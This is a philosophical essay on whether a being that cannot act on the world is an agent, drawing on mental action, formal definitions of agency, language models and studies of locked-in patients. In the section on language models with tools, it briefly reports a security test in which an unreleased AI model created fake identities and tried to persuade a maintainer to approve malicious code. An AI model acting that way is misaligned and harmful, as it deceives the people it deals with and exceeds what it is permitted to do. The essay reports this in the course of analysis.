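Wu's own solution is that one event can be controlled in some respects and automatic in others. He describes a mathematics student who needs an axiom of set theory in an exam. She has a huge number of propositions in memory and could do many things with each, such as use it in a proof or put it in a song. To think, she has to select one proposition to recall and one thing to do with it. Wu holds that what she does is controlled in a given respect if her intention to do that very thing shapes the selection. So if someone intends to imagine a pink elephant, her imagining a pink elephant is controlled, but the direction it faces may be automatic.

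This lets us accept part of what each side claims. In another of Strawson's comparisons, throwing a dart is an action, but the dart's entering the board isn't. That seems true, but hitting the board is still something the player did. Similarly, working out an answer is an action, even if the answer's arrival may not be.

Philosophers disagree about whether remembering is an action. According to *Memory as Skill*, Mele denies that it is, because he holds that something is an action only if an agent can try to do it. In his view a man can't, strictly speaking, try to remember what he had for dinner. He can only try to bring it about that he remembers, for example by asking himself what else he did that day. *Remembering as a mental action* argues that remembering is an action, because memory reconstructs the past imperfectly and so needs control, either through reflection or through feelings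 about whether a result is right. This disagreement matters little to the being without effectors, because it can ask itself questions whether or not the remembering that follows is also an action.

### Whether thinking feels like something one does

Strawson also appeals to his own experience of thinking, which is mostly waiting for thoughts to come. Seli accepts this description but suspects that Strawson's beliefs about agency have influenced his experience. If so, the experience isn't independent evidence for those beliefs.

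To show that beliefs can have this effect, Seli cites a 1999 experiment by Daniel Wegner and Thalia Wheatley. A participant and a confederate of the experimenters jointly moved a cursor around a screen showing about fifty items. Sometimes the confederate forced the cursor to stop on one item. The participant had heard that item's name through headphones thirty, five or one second before the stop, or one second after it. Participants rated a forced stop as more intended the sooner it followed the name. In a 2014 study by Margaret Lynn and colleagues, people who had read essays against free will showed less intentional binding, an effect in which a voluntary action and its result seem closer together in time than they are.

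Both experiments involved bodily movements, and neither shows what caused Strawson's experience. The suspicion also applies to his opponents, whose belief that they produce their own thoughts may be why they feel that they do. Seli concludes that we can't tell from experience which mental events are actions. He quotes Joëlle Proust, who says people give "surprisingly varied" answers when asked whether thinking feels like wilful activity.

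Proust has her own explanation of why it can feel this way. As Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes it, people predict how their thinking will go, and mechanisms called comparators check the predictions against what happens. A match would produce a sense of agency. A fault in the process might help explain why some people with schizophrenia report that someone else has put thoughts into their minds. Seli raises John Campbell's worry that such a mechanism would have to be sensitive to what thoughts mean to tell whether a thought was the intended one.

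Christopher Peacocke starts from the fact that people can know what they are doing with their bodies without looking. In *Mental action and self-awareness* (2009), he argues that they are aware of their mental actions in the same general way. If so, the motionless patient can know that she is reciting a poem much as she once knew that she was waving. A being that had never had a body might also have this awareness, as long as the awareness doesn't depend on the systems that control movement. Irwin Feinberg suggested in 1978 that thinking may itself be a motor process, in which case the being might lack both thought and this awareness.

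### Multiplying 17 by 24

Suppose the motionless patient hears a nurse say that she has been on the ward for seventeen days. Without choosing to, she starts to wonder how many hours that is. She could let the question go, but she decides to multiply 17 by 24.

Someone multiplying 17 by 24 in her head needs a method. The idea of splitting 24 into 20 and 4 comes to her, and she adopts it, though she could have rejected it and looked for another. She then asks herself what 17 times 20 is, and 340 comes to mind. She controls which question she asks but not which number comes to mind, and she wouldn't want to control the number, because someone who could choose the product wouldn't be calculating.

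She now has to remember 340 while she multiplies 17 by 4, so she repeats it silently. A trolley rattles past and she starts to wonder whether it is lunchtime. The distraction happens to her, but when she notices it she goes back to the sum. The number 68 comes to mind. She adds it to 340 and gets 398, which feels wrong. She doesn't produce this feeling, but it is up to her whether to ignore it. She adds again, gets 408, and checks the result another way: 20 times 24 is 480, and subtracting three 24s leaves 408. She now believes she has been there for 408 hours, and she can't decide to believe anything else.

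Strawson would point out that each number simply came to her mind. But they came in that order because she sought them in that order, and she would have sought different ones if the nurse had said eighteen days. A feverish patient who has "seventeen twenty-fours are four hundred and eight" going round in her head like a tune also has the right answer in mind, but she isn't working it out.

Even on Strawson's view, the motionless patient acts when she sets her mind to the problem and again when she brings her attention back to it. His view implies only that less of her thinking is action than she may suppose. So if mental actions count at all, she is an agent even if Strawson is right.

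### A being that can't steer its thinking

The being with no means of acting on the world could do the same sum, provided it can direct its attention, ask itself questions and go back over its steps. These abilities are means of acting on its own thoughts.

A second being might lack these as well. Its thoughts come in a sensible order. It wonders how many hours there are in seventeen days, and some time later it has the answer. But it can't drop the question, try another method or return to the problem after a distraction. It may want things, and may even acquire intentions without forming them, like the man on his usual route home. The phrase "no means of action" could describe both beings, but the argument from deciding applies only to the one that can direct its thinking.

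Pamela Hieronymi might still find some agency in the other. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she distinguishes *managerial* control, in which people take steps to influence their own attitudes, from *evaluative* control. People have evaluative control over a belief because it embodies their answer to a question, and they can reconsider that answer. For example, a woman who thinks a shop is open changes her mind when she sees that its lights are off, without having to manage her belief.

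The being that can't steer its thinking might change its mind for good reasons too. But if it can return to a question when it sees reason to, it can partly steer its thinking after all. If its answers merely change as new reasons occur to it, it is rational, but it is hard to identify anything it does. The blog post *Mental actions* argues that even a wandering mind is as active as a person who wanders aimlessly around an unfamiliar city. However, such a person can usually stop or turn back, and this being can't do anything comparable.

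### Whether consciousness requires agency

Some philosophers would deny that a being unable to steer its thinking could be fully conscious. Brian O'Shaughnessy argued in 2000 that being awake depends on mental action. He reasoned that it can't depend on bodily action, because a completely paralysed person can be awake. People who are awake can usually understand why one thought follows another, whereas in a dream a monster may give way to a football match for no apparent reason. O'Shaughnessy believed that waking thoughts make sense in this way because people steer their own thinking when they are awake.

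Matthew Soteriou (2013) connected agency with self-consciousness. Someone who sets a belief aside for the sake of argument has to stop relying on it in her reasoning. She is following a restriction she placed on herself, so she is aware of herself as an agent.

Neither argument shows that everyone who is awake must be exercising agency. In a daydream, thoughts of a football match, tonight's dinner and a film star may follow one another without any intention. A supposition can also come to mind without the person deciding to adopt it. Some people report solving puzzles in their dreams, so mental action doesn't seem to be limited to waking life.

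A 2024 revision of both arguments therefore extends the claim from being awake to having any conscious experience at all, including dreams. On this view, everything a person is conscious of is either a potential reason for her to use a power to act, or the use of that power. Someone who sees a fierce dog, for instance, is aware of a potential reason to run. Agency wouldn't be part of the concept of consciousness, but there could be no conscious experience without it. In the same way, the concept of colour doesn't include taking up space, but nothing can be coloured without taking up space.

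If this is right, a conscious being without a body must have some power of agency, and power over its own thoughts would be enough. The being that can't steer its thinking would then have no experiences, and any conscious being would have agency in itself, even if it had never made a decision.

But the revised argument doesn't establish this. A pain may be a reason to call for help for anyone who can call, but it doesn't follow that whoever feels the pain can call, or can do anything about it even in thought. A defender could reply that a pain isn't a reason for a being that has no power to respond to it. That may be so, but the defender would then need to show that such a being couldn't feel pain without having a reason to act. Without that argument, we can't conclude that a bodiless being is an agent just because it is conscious. We would also need to know whether it can drop one line of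 thought and take up another.

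## Whether an agent must be able to affect its surroundings

The argument from deciding relied on an account of agency that starts with human intentional action, but biologists and engineers often start with bacteria, robots or programs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, beings incapable of intentional action can apparently be genuine agents. If a bacterium is an agent, it can't be because it makes decisions, and the obvious alternative is that it affects its surroundings. Several definitions therefore make such an effect part of agency. On most of them, the being without effectors isn't an agent, however well it calculates.

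### Minimal agency

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency* (2009), describe an agent as a system that does something by itself, according to certain goals or norms, within an environment. They derive three conditions from this:

- *Individuality:* the system marks itself off from its surroundings and doesn't need an observer to say where it ends.
- *Interactional asymmetry:* the system is an active source of what passes between it and its surroundings.
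- *Normativity:* the system regulates this exchange by norms of its own, so that things can go well or badly for it and not only for somebody watching.

A bacterium that swims towards food meets all three conditions. It repairs its own membrane, drives its own movement, and will die if it doesn't feed. A person with a Parkinson's tremor is the source of the movement, but the tremor doesn't follow any norm of hers. A kitten warmed by its mother has a norm, since it must stay within a certain temperature range, but the mother does the regulating. Likewise, when a nurse turns the motionless patient over to prevent sores, the patient has a norm but the nurse does the regulating.

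It is hard to say what makes a system an active source. Barandiaran and colleagues reject the idea that it must supply the energy, because a gliding bird gets most of its energy from the wind. They also doubt that statistics of cause and effect are enough, because a woman diving off a cliff and a woman falling off it move through the air in nearly the same way. Their solution is that an agent changes the conditions under which it and its surroundings affect each other. They write the ordinary exchange between a system in state S and an environment in state E as a pair of equations:

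dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Each side changes in a way that depends on both, under a set of conditions Q. For an agent, a further equation holds some of the time:

Δp = H_T(S), where p is one of the conditions in Q

During an interval T, the system's own state changes one of the conditions. For example, a diver uses her muscles to go from standing on rock to falling freely, and gravity then pulls her down. In extreme cases, an agent only needs to be able to stop an exchange.

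The being without effectors fails this condition, because nothing outside it ever depends on its state. It doesn't even have an environment by the paper's definition, which includes only outside processes that both affect the system and are affected by it.

The motionless patient counts as an agent, but for a reason unrelated to her decisions. Her body still sweats when she is hot, and her cells pump ions across their membranes. Barandiaran and colleagues say that living things are agents whenever their conditions require this kind of regulation. A patient in a dreamless coma also sweats, so she would qualify too. Their full definition makes something an agent *for a particular exchange* with its environment, so the motionless patient can be an agent in controlling her temperature but not in her dealings with her brother.

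She might also be able to halt an exchange. If a conversation in the room upsets her, she can turn her attention to a poem, and the voices then have less effect on what she thinks and feels. The definition requires that a change in the exchange help to maintain the system, but what it maintains may be habits or psychological stability, not only metabolism. On a generous reading, shutting out the voices makes her an agent, and a being that could hear but had no effectors might qualify in the same way. But this stretches the definition, because nothing in the room changes.

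### A power to move or refrain

In *A Metaphysics for Freedom* (2012), Helen Steward argues that agents settle matters that were open until they acted. They do this through a two-way power to do something or refrain from it. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, quote her description of agents as "entities that things can be up to". In their example, it can be up to a cat whether it scratches the couch, but not whether it sheds hair.

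Steward also requires that an agent be able to move at least part of its body. The motionless patient can't do this, and she can't refrain from moving either. Putnam's super-spartan keeps still although he could scream, so his stillness, unlike hers, is up to him.

However, it is up to her whether to finish multiplying 17 by 24 or drop it. This is also a power to do something or refrain, and the being without effectors has it if it can direct its thinking. A two-way power therefore doesn't require a body, so requiring bodily movement needs a separate justification. Steward builds her account around animals, and most of what is up to an animal concerns how it moves. That is a good reason to count creatures that move themselves as agents, but not to exclude a being that settles only what it thinks about.

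### Sensors and effectors

Textbooks of artificial intelligence usually require less than Steward does. An agent needs only sensors and effectors under Russell and Norvig's definition, not norms or a power to refrain, so both an electric door and a person qualify. Stan Franklin and Art Graesser added in 1996 that an autonomous agent pursues its own agenda and acts so as to affect what it will sense later. A being without effectors meets neither definition because it can't act on its environment.

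*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) has a slightly different condition, which it calls *action generation*. A system must be able to specify actions that serve an objective, given information from its environment. Specifying an action isn't the same as carrying it out. The motionless patient can specify that lifting her left hand would get her the glass of water, but the being without effectors has no outward actions to choose from.

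### Adapting to a different world

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent causally, roughly as a system that would adapt its policy, or rule for choosing actions, if its actions influenced the world differently. A rock that happens to fit a pipe may block the water, but it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider. A firm trying to maximise its profits would change its prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to them.

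Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can choose to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and slips to the other side with probability 0.25. There is cheese on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If it chooses left, its chance is 0.3. If experimenters start putting the cheese mostly on the left, and the mouse learns this over many trials, it will switch to choosing left. It will also switch if the cheese stays mostly on the right but the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse usually ends up on the side it didn't choose.

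To test whether the mouse chooses for the sake of an effect, the experimenters can also stop its choice from affecting anything. If they decide where the mouse ends up regardless of its choice, it has no reason to respond to where the cheese is. Kenton and colleagues count something as a decision only if it stops adapting in this way once its effects are removed.

If a system's states never affect anything outside it, no policy gets better results than any other, so the system could not change its policy for the sake of its results. Applied to a model of what the system now does to the outside world, Kenton and colleagues' method would find no decisions and therefore no agent.

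Suppose the motionless patient's brother mentions that the house she preferred is damp, and she changes her mind. She knows that her preference affects nothing, but it still adapts to what she learns. By Kenton and colleagues' test it therefore isn't a decision, although most people would call it one.

But their definition concerns what a system *would* do. Suppose surgeons repaired the patient's nerve pathway but crossed the connections, so that her right hand moved whenever she tried to move her left. Once she knew, she would adapt. If the comparison includes such situations, she is an agent even while she is paralysed. Similarly, if someone connected the decisions of the being without effectors to a mechanical arm, it might learn to use the arm. Deciding which interventions to include is the same problem as deciding which circumstances are relevant to an ability, or which triggering conditions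 are relevant to a disposition. Kenton and colleagues don't solve it, because they assume that the experimenter already has a suitable set of variables and interventions.

### Empowerment in bits

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced *empowerment* in 2005 to measure how much a system's actions can influence what it later senses. As *Empowerment* (2013) explains, the measure treats the world as a communication channel that runs from the system's actuators to its own sensors. For a single step, the formula is:

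empowerment = max over p(A) of I(A; S′)

A is the action, S′ is the sensor reading that follows, and p(A) is how often the system takes each action. I is their *mutual information*, the number of bits by which knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the reading. The maximum is the value of I for the mix of actions that makes it largest. Klyubin and colleagues measured the influence of a sequence of actions fixed in advance, while *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) uses a version in which each action can depend on what has happened so far.

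Suppose the patient who can still move an eye looks up for "yes" and down for "no", and a nurse says aloud which answer she thinks she saw. The nurse's spoken answer is the patient's sensor reading. In the table, the patient uses both signals equally often whenever she has two.

| The patient's signals | Uncertainty about what she will hear | Uncertainty left once her signal is known | Empowerment |
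|---|---|---|---|
| None, or only one | any amount | the same amount | 0 bits |
| Two, always read correctly | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Two, read correctly 70% of the time | 1 bit | about 0.88 bits | about 0.12 bits |
| Two, read correctly half the time | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |

The 0.88 comes from −0.7 log₂ 0.7 − 0.3 log₂ 0.3. A signal that gets through 70% of the time carries only about an eighth as much information as a reliable one, so over a long conversation the patient would need between eight and nine such signals to match one reliable signal. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) explains that a system with perfect control over N distinguishable outcomes has log₂ N bits. If the patient could reliably pick any of 26 letters, she would have about 4.7 bits per choice.

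The motionless patient has 0 bits, at least when only effects on the room are counted. She would also have 0 bits in a coma, so the number doesn't indicate whether she has a will. It also doesn't distinguish a prisoner who is planning his escape from one who has lost interest in everything, because it depends on what they could do and not on what they want.

Empowerment isn't quite a measure of agency for others either. *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) points out that influence counts only if the system can observe it. If the prisoner pushes a note through a crack in the wall and never learns who found it, he may have changed somebody's life, but the note adds nothing to his empowerment. Empowerment comes closest to measuring specific ability, which is what a system can do here and now. It also presupposes a list of the system's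 actions, and the question is whether the motionless patient has any. If reciting a poem and doing a sum are both actions, and she can notice which she is doing, she has at least 1 bit of empowerment.

### Redrawing the boundary

Her thoughts count as effects on her surroundings only if the boundary between her and her surroundings lies somewhere inside her head. This suggests an objection to every definition that requires outward effects. Suppose the being without effectors multiplies 17 by 24. It stores 340, works out 68, and retrieves 340 to add the two. If the boundary encloses the whole being, nothing crosses it. If it encloses only the part that chooses the next step, the memory lies outside, so storing a number is an action and retrieving it is perception.

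If the memory can reliably hold any one of eight numbers, the choosing part has three bits of empowerment. It may also pass the causal test, because if it found out that the memory returned every number backwards, it could store 043 to get 340. Similarly, an engineer could describe a program that writes its intermediate results on a scratchpad as affecting its surroundings or as affecting only itself.

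*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025), by Abel and colleagues, defends a general version of this idea. They argue that whether something is an agent depends on a frame of reference, which settles its boundary, what counts as the source of its actions, what counts as pursuing a goal, and which changes in behaviour count as adaptation. They regard these choices as arbitrary. Kenton and colleagues similarly accept that what counts as a decision depends on which variables a model includes. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) adds that their method can give different answers for what is essentially the same causal model. The mouse counts as an agent if the model has separate variables for the rules connecting its parts, but not if it omits them.

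*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) replies that agency would then be a property of perspective, not an objective feature of the system. But a train passenger's speed also depends on the frame of reference, and it is still a fact that she is moving at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the platform. Similarly, it could be a fact that the being acts relative to one boundary but not relative to another.

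Barandiaran and colleagues reply differently. They argue that if an observer has to draw the boundary, the observer must already be an agent, so someone else would have to draw the observer's boundary, and so on without end. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) makes the same point. This argument works against the view that agency exists only where someone ascribes it. It is less effective against Abel and colleagues, because a frame of reference doesn't need anyone to adopt it, just as the passenger would have the same speed relative to an empty platform.

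A better reason not to allow just any boundary is that almost everything would then affect its surroundings. If we draw the boundary around a clock's pendulum, for example, the hands are part of its surroundings, and the pendulum affects how they move. Requiring an agent to affect its surroundings would then exclude hardly anything, so anyone who wants to keep the requirement needs a principled way to draw the boundary.

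*When is an action caused from within?* (2019) proposes that an agent has stable causal borders that it defines and maintains itself. Barandiaran and colleagues similarly count processes as part of a system if they depend on one another to keep going. If the being's memory and the part that chooses its next step depend on each other in this way, both belong to the being, and it does not affect its surroundings after all. By the same standard, the motionless patient's damaged nerve pathway is probably part of her, as ordinary speech suggests. The standard is less clear for tools, because Barandiaran and colleagues leave open whether things in the environment that regularly depend on an agent should count as part of it.

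But fixing the boundary doesn't show that an agent's actions must cross it. Suppose two women multiply 17 by 24 by the same method. One keeps the intermediate result, 340, in her head, while the other writes it on a slip of paper and looks back at it. Only the second affects her surroundings, but it would be odd to say that only she is acting when she calculates. The paper does make an important difference, though, because somebody else could read it and see evidence of her calculation.

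### Language models with and without tools

Researchers disagree about how much outward effects matter to whether language models are agents. A chatbot has a means of action, since its text can influence whoever reads it. But van Lier, in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency* (2023), argues that such a model doesn't produce meaningful text by itself, because a user has to find the right prompt, check the result and correct it. She concludes that the model is a dependent part of a collaborative agent that includes the supervising user.

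Tools extend what a model can affect. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) describes a security test in which the UK's AI Security Institute observed Anthropic's then-unreleased model Mythos 5. In pursuing its goal, the model created several fake identities and tried to persuade a software maintainer to approve malicious code. If outward effects in pursuit of a goal are enough for agency, the model was an agent.

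Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil think an agent needs more than the ability to affect its surroundings. On their account, an agent's actions and goals depend on its environment, on the actions available to it, and on what it has learned and done as an individual. In 2024 they concluded that language models were not yet agents, but they saw combining an existing agent architecture with tools such as Coscientist, an AI system for chemical research, as a way forward. In their view, a laboratory that designs and runs its own experiments affects its surroundings in many ways, but people still prescribe what it does and how.

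The three conditions for minimal agency have led to opposite conclusions. Fourie reports that Barandiaran and Almendros applied them to current language models and concluded that the models are not agents. Longin (2020), in *Towards a Middle-Ground Theory of Agency for Artificial Intelligence*, argues that AI systems in general meet all three. In Longin's account, an observer can tell a system apart from its environment, the system uses computing resources to interact with that environment, and its programmers give it a goal, such as reducing its errors. Longin concludes that the conditions are too broad and prefers a scale with several kinds of agency.

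Longin applies the conditions more loosely than Barandiaran and colleagues intended. They require a system to establish its own boundary, and they exclude systems that only optimise a function someone else has fixed. On their reading, a language model wouldn't become an agent however many tools it was given, because tools don't give it norms of its own.

The causal definition is harder to apply. Kenton and colleagues say that a policy learned through reinforcement learning generally isn't an agent once training is over, because it no longer adapts. In their view, the agent is the whole process that trained it. But a language model can respond to new information in its prompt without further training. If a user tells it that the "save" and "delete" commands have been swapped, and it reliably switches to the other command, it seems to adapt in the way the definition requires. A model without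 tools might pass a similar test by rephrasing an answer when told that the reader will take jokes literally.

### What the definitions are for

Most of these definitions serve practical purposes. Kenton and colleagues want to find goal-directed AI systems because such systems could be dangerous, and they qualify their description of agency's central feature with "for our purposes". Empowerment can lead a learning program to explore when rewards are rare. An engineer who builds a robot has to decide on its inputs and outputs. For these purposes, it may not matter whether a sealed system makes decisions that never affect anything, so the definitions can reasonably exclude such a system. But that exclusion isn't evidence that the system lacks agency in itself.

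Barandiaran and colleagues are more ambitious and clearly mean to describe what agency is. They offer necessary and sufficient conditions for it and test them against the ways people use words such as "action". Barandiaran (2025) also argues in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* that self-maintaining systems ground a distinctive form of causation.

The 2009 paper makes a good case that its conditions are sufficient, since it is hard to think of something that meets all three and isn't an agent. It gives less support to the claim that an agent must regulate an exchange with its environment. Its examples of things that fail this condition include a gas in a container, a cell through whose membrane water passes by osmosis, and the kitten, but none is a being that directs its own thoughts and can't move. The paper also includes an environment in its description of agency before deriving any conditions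 from that description. It says that its definition probably won't fit every legitimate use of the word, and the being without effectors may be a case it doesn't fit.

Even predicting a system's behaviour sometimes requires knowing more than what it can affect now. If a prisoner has decided to leave at the first chance, that decision will explain why he walks out when somebody forgets to lock the door. A guard who measured only the prisoner's present influence on his surroundings would miss the decision. The causal definition can account for it because it covers what the prisoner would do if the door were open. His empowerment while the door is locked, however, is the same whether he has decided to leave or stay.

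## Evidence from people who cannot move

The motionless patient is invented, but some real people are in nearly the same position. A philosopher can simply stipulate that someone who can't move still wants things and makes decisions, but doctors and researchers have had to find out whether this is true of particular people.

Researchers know most about people who keep a little movement. The American neurologists Fred Plum and Jerome Posner defined locked-in syndrome in 1966. According to Vidal (2018), in *Hacia una fenomenología del síndrome de cautiverio*, it has two main causes. A stroke in the brainstem can cut the pathways that carry commands to the muscles without damaging the cerebral hemispheres, or a disease such as amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) can gradually destroy the nerve cells that control movement. Patients who can still move an eye have the classic form, while those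 in the *complete locked-in state* have no voluntary movement.

Vidal retells the story of Julia Tavalaro, who had a stroke in 1966 at age 29. Her doctors diagnosed a *vegetative state*, in which patients are awake at times but make only reflex movements. Her mother and sister thought she was conscious, but nobody believed them. In 1973 a speech therapist, Arlene Kraat, asked her to blink twice, and she did. Kraat then asked her to answer by looking up. Tavalaro later wrote that she felt whole for the first time in six years.

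Tavalaro had a will and a working means of action all that time, but nobody treated her eye movements as answers. On the recognition reading, she became an agent for others when Kraat began to treat them that way, and she could soon affect what people around her did. Her memoir is also evidence that someone can go on wanting and deciding for years while her doctors think she is unconscious.

### Following instructions in a scanner

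Kraat's method works only if the patient can move something. In 2006 Adrian Owen and colleagues reported in *Science* a way to give instructions to a patient who could not. A 23-year-old woman had suffered a brain injury in a traffic accident five months earlier, and her doctors had diagnosed a vegetative state. The researchers put her in a functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) scanner, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. They asked her to imagine playing tennis for thirty seconds at a time, with rests between, and in other trials to imagine walking through the rooms of her home.

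When she heard the tennis instruction, activity increased in her supplementary motor area, a region that helps prepare movements. When she heard the other instruction, activity increased in regions people use to find their way around. The researchers could not distinguish her responses from those of healthy volunteers. They concluded that she was aware of herself and her surroundings and had chosen to cooperate.

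Critics replied that the scans didn't firmly establish awareness or intention. Hearing the word "tennis" might have been enough to cause the activity, since brains process speech without any decision to do so. *Can she hear me?* describes a 2005 study in which patients who showed only slight signs of awareness processed language passively, with brain activity similar to that of healthy people. Owen's team answered that a mere reaction to a word should fade quickly, whereas the woman's activity lasted for the full thirty seconds.

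In a larger study published in 2010, Martin Monti and colleagues scanned 54 patients in Cambridge and Liège using the same two tasks. Twenty-three had been diagnosed as being in a vegetative state and 31 in a *minimally conscious state*, in which patients show some signs of awareness, but not reliably. Five of the 54 produced the right brain activity when asked, including four diagnosed as vegetative. When doctors examined these five again at the bedside, they found some sign of awareness in three but no voluntary behaviour in the other two.

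One man then used the tasks to answer questions about his life, such as whether his father's name was Alexander. The researchers asked him to imagine playing tennis for one answer and moving around a familiar place for the other. The cue was always the neutral word "answer", so it couldn't explain which kind of brain activity followed. The researchers could read the correct answer to five of six questions from his scans, but found no clear answer to the sixth. They still couldn't communicate with him at the bedside.

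Doctors now use the term *cognitive motor dissociation* for patients who follow commands in their brain activity but not in their behaviour. The largest study so far, *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (Bodien, Allanson and colleagues, 2024), combined data that six centres collected between 2006 and 2023 on 353 adults with brain injuries. Staff examined each person at the bedside with a standard scale. The centres then used fMRI, electroencephalography (EEG, which records electrical activity through the scalp) or both to test whether the person could follow commands.

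Of the 353 people, 241 did not follow commands at the bedside. Sixty of these (25%) followed them in their brain activity. They included 28 of the 140 people whose behaviour suggested they were completely unconscious. The other 32 had already shown some sign of awareness, such as following an object with their eyes. The rate was 36% after a head injury and 9% after a cardiac arrest, which deprives the whole brain of oxygen.

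These figures don't show how common the condition is among all such patients. The participants weren't a random sample, and those with long-standing injuries had survived long enough to reach a specialised centre. The centres also used different tasks and methods, and their rates ranged from 2% to 45%.

### What passing and failing show

To pass, a patient has to understand an instruction, remember it, start the task and keep it going, over several minutes. If she imagines playing tennis because someone asked her to, she performs a mental action. A positive result is therefore good evidence of agency in a person whose body doesn't respond.

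Imagining a game of tennis is different from trying to play one, but some centres in the 2024 study told patients to open and close their hands. If a patient's hand stays still while her brain activity changes in the right way, she may well be trying to move it. That would be evidence of naked trying that, unlike the evidence from Landry's patient, doesn't rely on her own report. However, Bodien and colleagues don't give a separate result for this instruction in their main figures, so we can't tell from those figures how often this happens.

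Failing the test shows much less than passing it. Of another 112 participants who could follow commands at the bedside or had recovered further, only 43 (38%) passed on fMRI or EEG. Even among healthy volunteers, between 70% and 100% passed in the centres' earlier trials. The researchers designed the tests to avoid false positives, accepting that the tests would miss many people.

If 38% of the unresponsive patients who could follow commands passed, and nobody passed by mistake, then about 65% of the 241 could follow commands (0.25 / 0.38 ≈ 0.65). This is only an illustration, since unresponsive patients may differ from those who respond at the bedside, but it shows that a result of 25% is compatible with a much higher true figure.

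The rate of cognitive motor dissociation was also higher among unresponsive patients who had both fMRI and EEG (46%) than among those who had only fMRI (18%) or only EEG (13%). Patients who take two tests have two chances to pass, and the centres may have chosen them differently. More worryingly, the two methods agreed little better than chance, perhaps because patients' awareness fluctuates between tests or because the tests require different abilities. Some positive results may also be false, although the researchers took precautions against this.

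Patients can fail the test for reasons unrelated to their will, such as being deaf, asleep or unable to understand the language. They may also decide not to cooperate. Others can see that a prisoner is refusing food, but a motionless patient who refuses to imagine tennis produces the same scan as someone who never heard the request.

It is also unclear what kind of agency a positive result establishes. Klein (2017), in *Consciousness, Intention, and Command-Following in the Vegetative State*, thinks the patients who pass in the scanner are probably conscious, but he denies that their responses show that they have intentions of their own. He compares them with people who have severe *akinetic mutism*, who can't form and maintain intentions to act and so do and say almost nothing of their own accord. The blog post *Consciousness in the persistent vegetative state* explains, in discussing Klein's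 argument, that people with this condition can still follow instructions and even answer questions when prompted.

A patient who imagines tennis for thirty seconds because an experimenter asked her to is doing something, even if she would never have thought of it herself. But a will, in the sense used here, includes the power to choose ends, and here the experimenters chose the end. Following a command is therefore weaker evidence of a will than of mental action.

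Monti's patient had to work out his answers for himself, but he too responded only when asked. A better test might let patients choose between imagining tennis and imagining their home, and switch whenever they liked. Researchers would still prompt them to begin, but the patients would decide what to imagine and when to change. The best evidence would be a patient who raised a subject that nobody had asked about.

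### Spelling in the complete locked-in state

Researchers have looked for such evidence in people with ALS. The disease can leave them completely unable to move, usually without the widespread brain damage that makes the scanner results hard to interpret. A *brain-computer interface* turns recorded brain activity into a signal that controls a device.

In 2017 Ujwal Chaudhary, Niels Birbaumer and colleagues claimed that such an interface had let completely locked-in people communicate. Four people with ALS took part, two in the complete locked-in state and two approaching it. A cap shone near-infrared light into their heads to measure changes in blood oxygen. The researchers asked questions with known answers and reported that a computer could distinguish "yes" from "no" about 70% of the time. Vidal, writing before the doubts emerged, quotes Birbaumer as calling the result a first sign that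 the complete locked-in state might be abolished for good.

Martin Spüler, a computer scientist, reanalysed the data and found no evidence that the readings distinguished the two answers. The German Research Foundation investigated and found that the data were incomplete, and *PLOS Biology* retracted the paper in December 2019. Chaudhary and Birbaumer defended their findings. The study no longer provides evidence that the four people answered, but the retraction doesn't show that they had nothing to say.

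Both men also worked on the implant study reported three years later in *Spelling interface using intracortical signals in a completely locked-in patient* (Chaudhary, Vlachos and colleagues, 2022). Its patient, born in 1985, was diagnosed with a form of ALS in 2015 and could neither speak nor walk by the end of that year. He used an eye-tracker until August 2017, when he could no longer fix his gaze. His family then read out letters while watching his eyes, taking any movement as "yes" and no movement as "no". He could say "no" by keeping his eyes still because he could have moved them instead.

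He expected to lose this too and asked for another way to communicate, so his family contacted Birbaumer and Chaudhary. Until February 2019, he could use a system that detected his eye movements through electrical recordings. The next month, surgeons put two small grids of 64 electrodes each into the regions of his brain that control and prepare movement. He had consented to the operation with his eyes before he lost control of them.

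For nearly three months the researchers asked him to attempt or imagine movements of his hand, tongue and feet, but the implant detected no consistent response. On day 86 they turned the firing rate of selected nerve cells into a tone, which rose when the cells fired faster and fell when they fired more slowly, and asked him to match a high or a low target tone. He could change the tone at his first attempt, matched a target on day 98 and began spelling on day 106.

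A synthetic voice read out groups of letters and then single letters. The patient raised the pitch of a tone for "yes" and lowered it for "no". *Brain Function, Learning, and Role of Feedback in Complete Paralysis* explains that he had to select each group and letter twice, the second time to confirm his choice. In the practice trials before spelling, he moved the tone in the right direction 86.6% of the time.

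The researchers ran sessions on 135 days. He reached the standard they required for spelling on 107 of them and produced intelligible text on 44. He averaged about one character, or 5.2 bits, a minute. The patient who can still move an eye would roughly match this rate if she reliably picked one letter a minute.

On his second day of free spelling, he thanked Birbaumer and the team. Many later messages were about his care. He wanted his head higher when he had visitors and asked everyone to put gel on his eyes more often. He also asked for goulash soup, a beer through his feeding tube and a loud album by the band Tool, and he invited his four-year-old son to watch Disney's *Robin Hood* with him. He suggested changes to the spelling program too, such as turning on word recognition.

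Three of the researchers in Chaudhary and colleagues' study rated whether the text was intelligible, so the results depend partly on their own judgement. Because they tried on many days, they might have found meaning in some short, garbled strings. But this can't explain long requests that fit the man's family and circumstances, since every letter required several correct answers.

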